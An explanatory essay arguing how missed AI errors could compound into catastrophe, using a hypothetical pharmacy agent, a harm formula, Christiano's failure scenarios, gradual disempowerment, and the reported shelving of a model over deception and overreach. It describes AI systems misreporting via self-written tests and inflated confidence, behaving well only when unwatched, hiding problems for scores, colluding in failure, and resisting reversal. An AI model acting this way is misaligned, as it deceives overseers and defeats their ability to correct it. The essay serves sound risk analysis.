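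Scientific publishing has run into the same limit. Researchers post early versions of their papers on arXiv, where volunteer moderators screen them without verifying the results. The site's operators reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, they limited each person to two submissions a month, which they called a stopgap.

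The cap is a crude way to ration moderators' time because it treats someone posting three good papers the same as someone posting three weak ones. Because it applies to each submitter, it also doesn't limit total submissions, which rose again in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

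## The argument from undetected errors to catastrophe

People can't check everything that AI systems produce, so some errors get through. Most do little harm. But several lines of research, taken together, suggest that missed errors could lead to catastrophe, meaning damage so widespread or lasting that society could not recover from it. The argument has five premises:

1. People give stronger systems more important work and supervise it less.
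2. The errors these systems still make are harder to detect.
3. Checking does not improve fast enough to compensate.
4. Missed errors accumulate, or many take effect at once.
5. Some of the resulting failures are permanent.

Each premise combines things researchers have observed with a forecast.

| Premise | Observed so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less supervision | Heavy users of a coding agent switch off approval more often than new users | Hospitals, banks and governments will do the same with critical work |
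| Harder errors | AI judges catch a smaller share of stronger models' errors | The decline will continue and extend to most kinds of work |
| Slow checking | Proof checkers keep up in mathematics, but human reviewers are scarce | Most other fields will lack anything as good as a proof checker |
| Accumulation | Agents copy one another's cheating in experiments | Failures will spread through real institutions faster than people can contain them |
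| Permanence | A single error can do permanent harm to a person | Whole societies will lose the ability to recover |

The evidence is strongest for the premises about reduced supervision and harder-to-detect errors. The premise that society could not recover is almost entirely a forecast. Someone who gave each of the five premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all five at about 17%, which is still a very large risk for an outcome this severe.

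### Where the argument comes from

The idea that small failures can combine into a disaster is older than modern AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, such as a nuclear plant, parts interact in ways operators don't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that people have little time to intervene. Adding a safety device can make things worse, because it can interact with the other parts.

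Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, applies similar reasoning to companies that let AI agents respond to software outages. He expects the agents to fix many problems, but predicts that one day they will face an outage they can't handle and make it worse while trying to fix it. People will arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

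AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways society could lose control. In the first, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, and the measures gradually stop reflecting what people want. For example, police who use AI to reduce complaints might eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures, while the official figures keep improving. In the second, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them. A crisis then sets off a chain of failures in automated systems, after which people cannot regain control.

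*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control gradually. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. A state that got its taxes from AI companies instead of workers would have much less reason to keep workers healthy and represented. This supports the claim that some losses are permanent, but it isn't really an argument about errors, because people could lose influence this way even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

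Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They warn that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own, that errors can spread between agents, and that agents built on the same model may fail together. But they found little evidence of such joint failures in real use. They also report that experts disagree deeply about whether humanity could lose control of AI, with some calling it implausible and others considering human extinction possible.

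### How one mistake could get through

Fluency, confidence, autonomy and high stakes can reinforce one another. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to maintain the software that checks prescriptions. The agent updates the dose limits for several hundred drugs and enters one drug's weekly limit as a daily limit.

The code is tidy and the agent's note explains the update clearly, so nothing looks wrong. The agent also wrote the tests, which contain the same mistake, so they pass. Because they pass, the agent reports 97% confidence. Staff review only changes with confidence below 90%, so nobody reads this one, and the agent installs it in every branch overnight.

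A second agent then uses the new limit to write labels and patient leaflets. A pharmacist who compares a label with the software finds that they agree. When branches start to run short of the drug, a third agent orders more of it. Each step removes a clue that might have exposed the mistake. Patients may be taking seven times the safe dose, but the company sees few errors, so it gives the agents more work.

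### Which factor matters most

The formula for undetected harm, H = N(1 − *a*)(1 − *rd*)C, shows how much each change could contribute. Suppose the chain's old agent made 1,000 changes a year and got 80% of them right. Staff reviewed every change and caught 80% of the errors, and each missed error cost an average of $1,000. The table shows the effect of replacing that agent with a better one, then adding the other changes one at a time. All the numbers are hypothetical.

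| Change | Expected undetected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Old agent | $40,000 |
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 98% | $4,000 |
| Reviewers catch 40% of the errors they see instead of 80% | $12,000 |
| Staff review only a quarter of the changes | $18,000 |
| The agent's confidence misleads staff, so they see only 10% of the errors | $19,200 |
| The agent makes ten times as many changes | $192,000 |
| Each missed error costs ten times as much | $1,920,000 |

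The harm is 48 times as high as it was with the old agent. The tenfold rise in volume cancels out the gain in accuracy, but each error does 10 times as much harm, and weaker checking multiplies the total by another 4.8.

Whatever numbers are used, the effect of weaker checking has a limit, because people can't miss more than 100% of the errors. If reviewers caught 80% to begin with, losing every check would multiply the harm by five at most. Volume and the harm per error have no such limit, so the argument can hold even if errors don't become harder to detect. Weaker checking could still be the largest factor where the original checks were excellent. If they had caught 99.9% of errors, losing them could multiply the harm by 1,000.

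Limiting the cost of each missed error would reduce the harm more than restoring the old review process. Keeping that cost at $1,000 would reduce the harm from $1.92 million to $192,000 without any extra review. The chain might achieve some of that by trying each change in one branch before installing it everywhere. Going back to reviewing every change would reduce the harm only to $1.2 million, because reviewers would still miss 60% of the errors. Also restoring the old detection rate would reduce it to $400,000.

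### Honest mistakes and misaligned goals

The pharmacy agent was trying to enter the right limit but entered the wrong one. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend, so it can do harm by pursuing those goals well.

Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. No test on the original levels could have distinguished an agent that pursued the coin from one that pursued the location, because both would have behaved identically.

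Weak checking can miss both honest mistakes and misaligned goals, but misaligned goals are harder to find by sampling. Suppose an agent makes an honest mistake in 1% of 10,000 tasks. Reviewers who check 500 tasks at random will find about five mistakes. If the agent instead misbehaves only when it can tell that nobody will check, the same reviewers will find nothing, however carefully they look.

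Christiano also points out that if developers give more responsibility to systems that look well behaved, looking well behaved becomes the best strategy for a system seeking influence. A crisis might then give many misaligned systems the same incentive to stop cooperating at the same time, so they could fail together for a reason that doesn't apply to honest mistakes.

People may not be able to tell which kind of failure they are seeing. An agent that doesn't report a missing file may have overlooked the problem, or it may have learned that reports without problems earn higher scores. Better training data might fix an oversight, but if the agent has learned to hide problems, more training with the same scoring could make it hide them better.

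### Will people give AI critical work?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations can change. For example, even if drug discovery gets faster, clinical trials will still take years. If they are right, hospitals and governments will have time to find problems before they depend on AI for everything.

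Unreliability also slows adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They say that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

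Companies have financial reasons for caution too. A pharmacy that poisons its customers will face lawsuits and lose business to competitors with more dependable software.

All of these pressures depend on people noticing the failures. Hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when researchers discovered how badly it worked. Adoption can also grow before reliability is high. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems became generally more reliable during 2025 and companies deployed far more of them, even though agents were still too unreliable for many uses. If buyers see only the errors that someone catches, they may expand their use of AI faster than its reliability justifies.

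Lawsuits have similar limits. A victim has to know that an error caused the harm and who was responsible, which Bengio and colleagues say is especially hard to establish when several agents were involved. A company also can't pay more than it has. If it is worth $10 million, a $10 billion disaster costs its owners no more than a $10 million one, so they have little financial reason to prevent the larger disaster.

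Competition can encourage or discourage careful oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that don't, because oversight is slow and expensive. This is most likely where customers can compare prices but not reliability. Airlines show that safety and competition can coexist, but regulators set their minimum safety standards and crashes are impossible to hide.

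So far, people have handed over work fastest in programming, where mistakes are often minor and easy to reverse. There is much weaker evidence of such rapid adoption in high-stakes fields, where a missed error could contribute to a catastrophe. Slow adoption in those fields would delay the danger, but would remove it only if people used the time to improve their checks. Kapoor and colleagues don't assume this will happen by itself. They say institutions need serious reform, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from AI's harms, the most neglected defence.

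### Can checking keep up?

Better AI also provides better checkers. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a proof that no person has read, and models can look for one another's mistakes. The argument for catastrophe would fail in any field where such checks became easy to run and dependable.

Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this will happen everywhere. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their own tests, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

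This result is partly reassuring, because the reviewers recognised the poor work. And if AI is weakest at the work that is hardest to check, people have less reason to rely on it for that work. But the papers had expert readers who were looking for flaws. A manager who asks an agent for a business strategy may lack the expertise or time to reject a bad one. Future models may also become able to convince experts with their open-ended work before they can do that work correctly.

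Kulveit and colleagues think AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee it closely. However, fixed limits, such as a cap on the payments an agent can make, don't require close oversight. A rule rejecting any increase of more than 20% in a dose limit would have stopped the pharmacy's mistake.

Fixed limits work best for harms that someone has anticipated. They are less useful in cases like Christiano's police department example, where every official measure looks good and the harm is that the measures no longer mean much.

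### Do missed errors add up?

Most unrelated errors don't combine into anything larger. A wrong invoice in one city and a bad translation in another remain two small problems, and societies already absorb huge numbers of human mistakes. For missed errors to become catastrophic, they have to either weaken something that people share or take effect at the same time.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual path to catastrophe, in which minor disruptions reduce society's ability to recover until a critical event overwhelms it. In the pharmacy, the wrong limit could spread into patient records that other agents later rely on, and the staff who knew the right doses may have left. Neither would be a disaster by itself, but both would make the next mistake harder to find and repair.

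Errors can be more dangerous when they take effect at the same time, even if they are no more common. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If all of them run the same model and share its faults, all 100 could fail together three or four times a year. Both cases average one hospital failure per day, but patients can go to another hospital only if one is still working.

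The average cost *C* therefore has to account for how many failures happen at once, and past incidents may be a poor guide to *C*. Christiano warns that people who are good at fixing small failures may never get a medium-sized one to alert them to a larger one. A record with few incidents could mean that they have removed the causes of a larger failure, or only its early signs. Companies could learn more by switching off a shared system for an hour to see whether staff can cope without it.

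### Could people undo the damage?

People may notice that things are going wrong and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only the feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although political conflict has often changed how people use technology. Workers could strike, voters could demand limits and governments could ban some uses. A trend that looks irreversible might then slow or reverse.

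Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken attempts to stop them. Christiano writes that there may be no clear moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong, since many would be getting richer. A country that slowed down alone could also fall behind economically and militarily.

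In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. He argued that people would then have no other way to get the work done, and that the AI systems could prevent them from reversing the change.

That last claim assumes the systems would try to stay in place, so it applies to misaligned AI much more than to honest mistakes. The pharmacy's software won't resist if someone restores the old dose limit. The chain might still struggle to replace the staff who used to do the work, but people can retrain, and other companies may have kept their experts. Without misaligned goals, it is much harder to explain why a whole society could never recover.

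Jedlička's objection isn't entirely reassuring either. He thinks the most serious disruption could come from people's reactions to AI, just as customers who fear a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Resistance might prevent a gradual loss of control but still lead to a sudden, destructive conflict.

### What safety tests and auditors can see

AI companies sometimes act on warnings. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people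 had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

OpenAI gave up a more autonomous model while its rivals were releasing new models quickly, which is evidence that competition doesn't always defeat caution. The case also shows that tests can catch deception before the public uses a model.

However, the decision shows only how OpenAI responded to a problem it found, not how many problems its tests miss. A model that was better at deception might have passed them. The tests also can't show how customers will use a model. A pharmacy could use a model that passed every test and still review only the changes the model was least confident about.

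Outside auditors could provide a second check. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

They agreed on dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing.

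Auditors with good access could find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether managers overruled the safety team and whether known problems stayed unfixed. They could also plant faults to measure the company's detection rate, but Stan's account of the commitments doesn't mention such tests.

Even thorough audits of AI developers would miss much of what the argument covers. The pharmacy's error would be in the pharmacy's records, not OpenAI's or Google's. A failure caused by several companies' agents interacting might not appear in an audit of any one of them. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every AI system could pass its audit while people steadily lost influence. To find errors that have already got through, someone would have to recheck finished work in places such as pharmacies, banks and government offices, and none of the five commitments with a deadline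 covers that.
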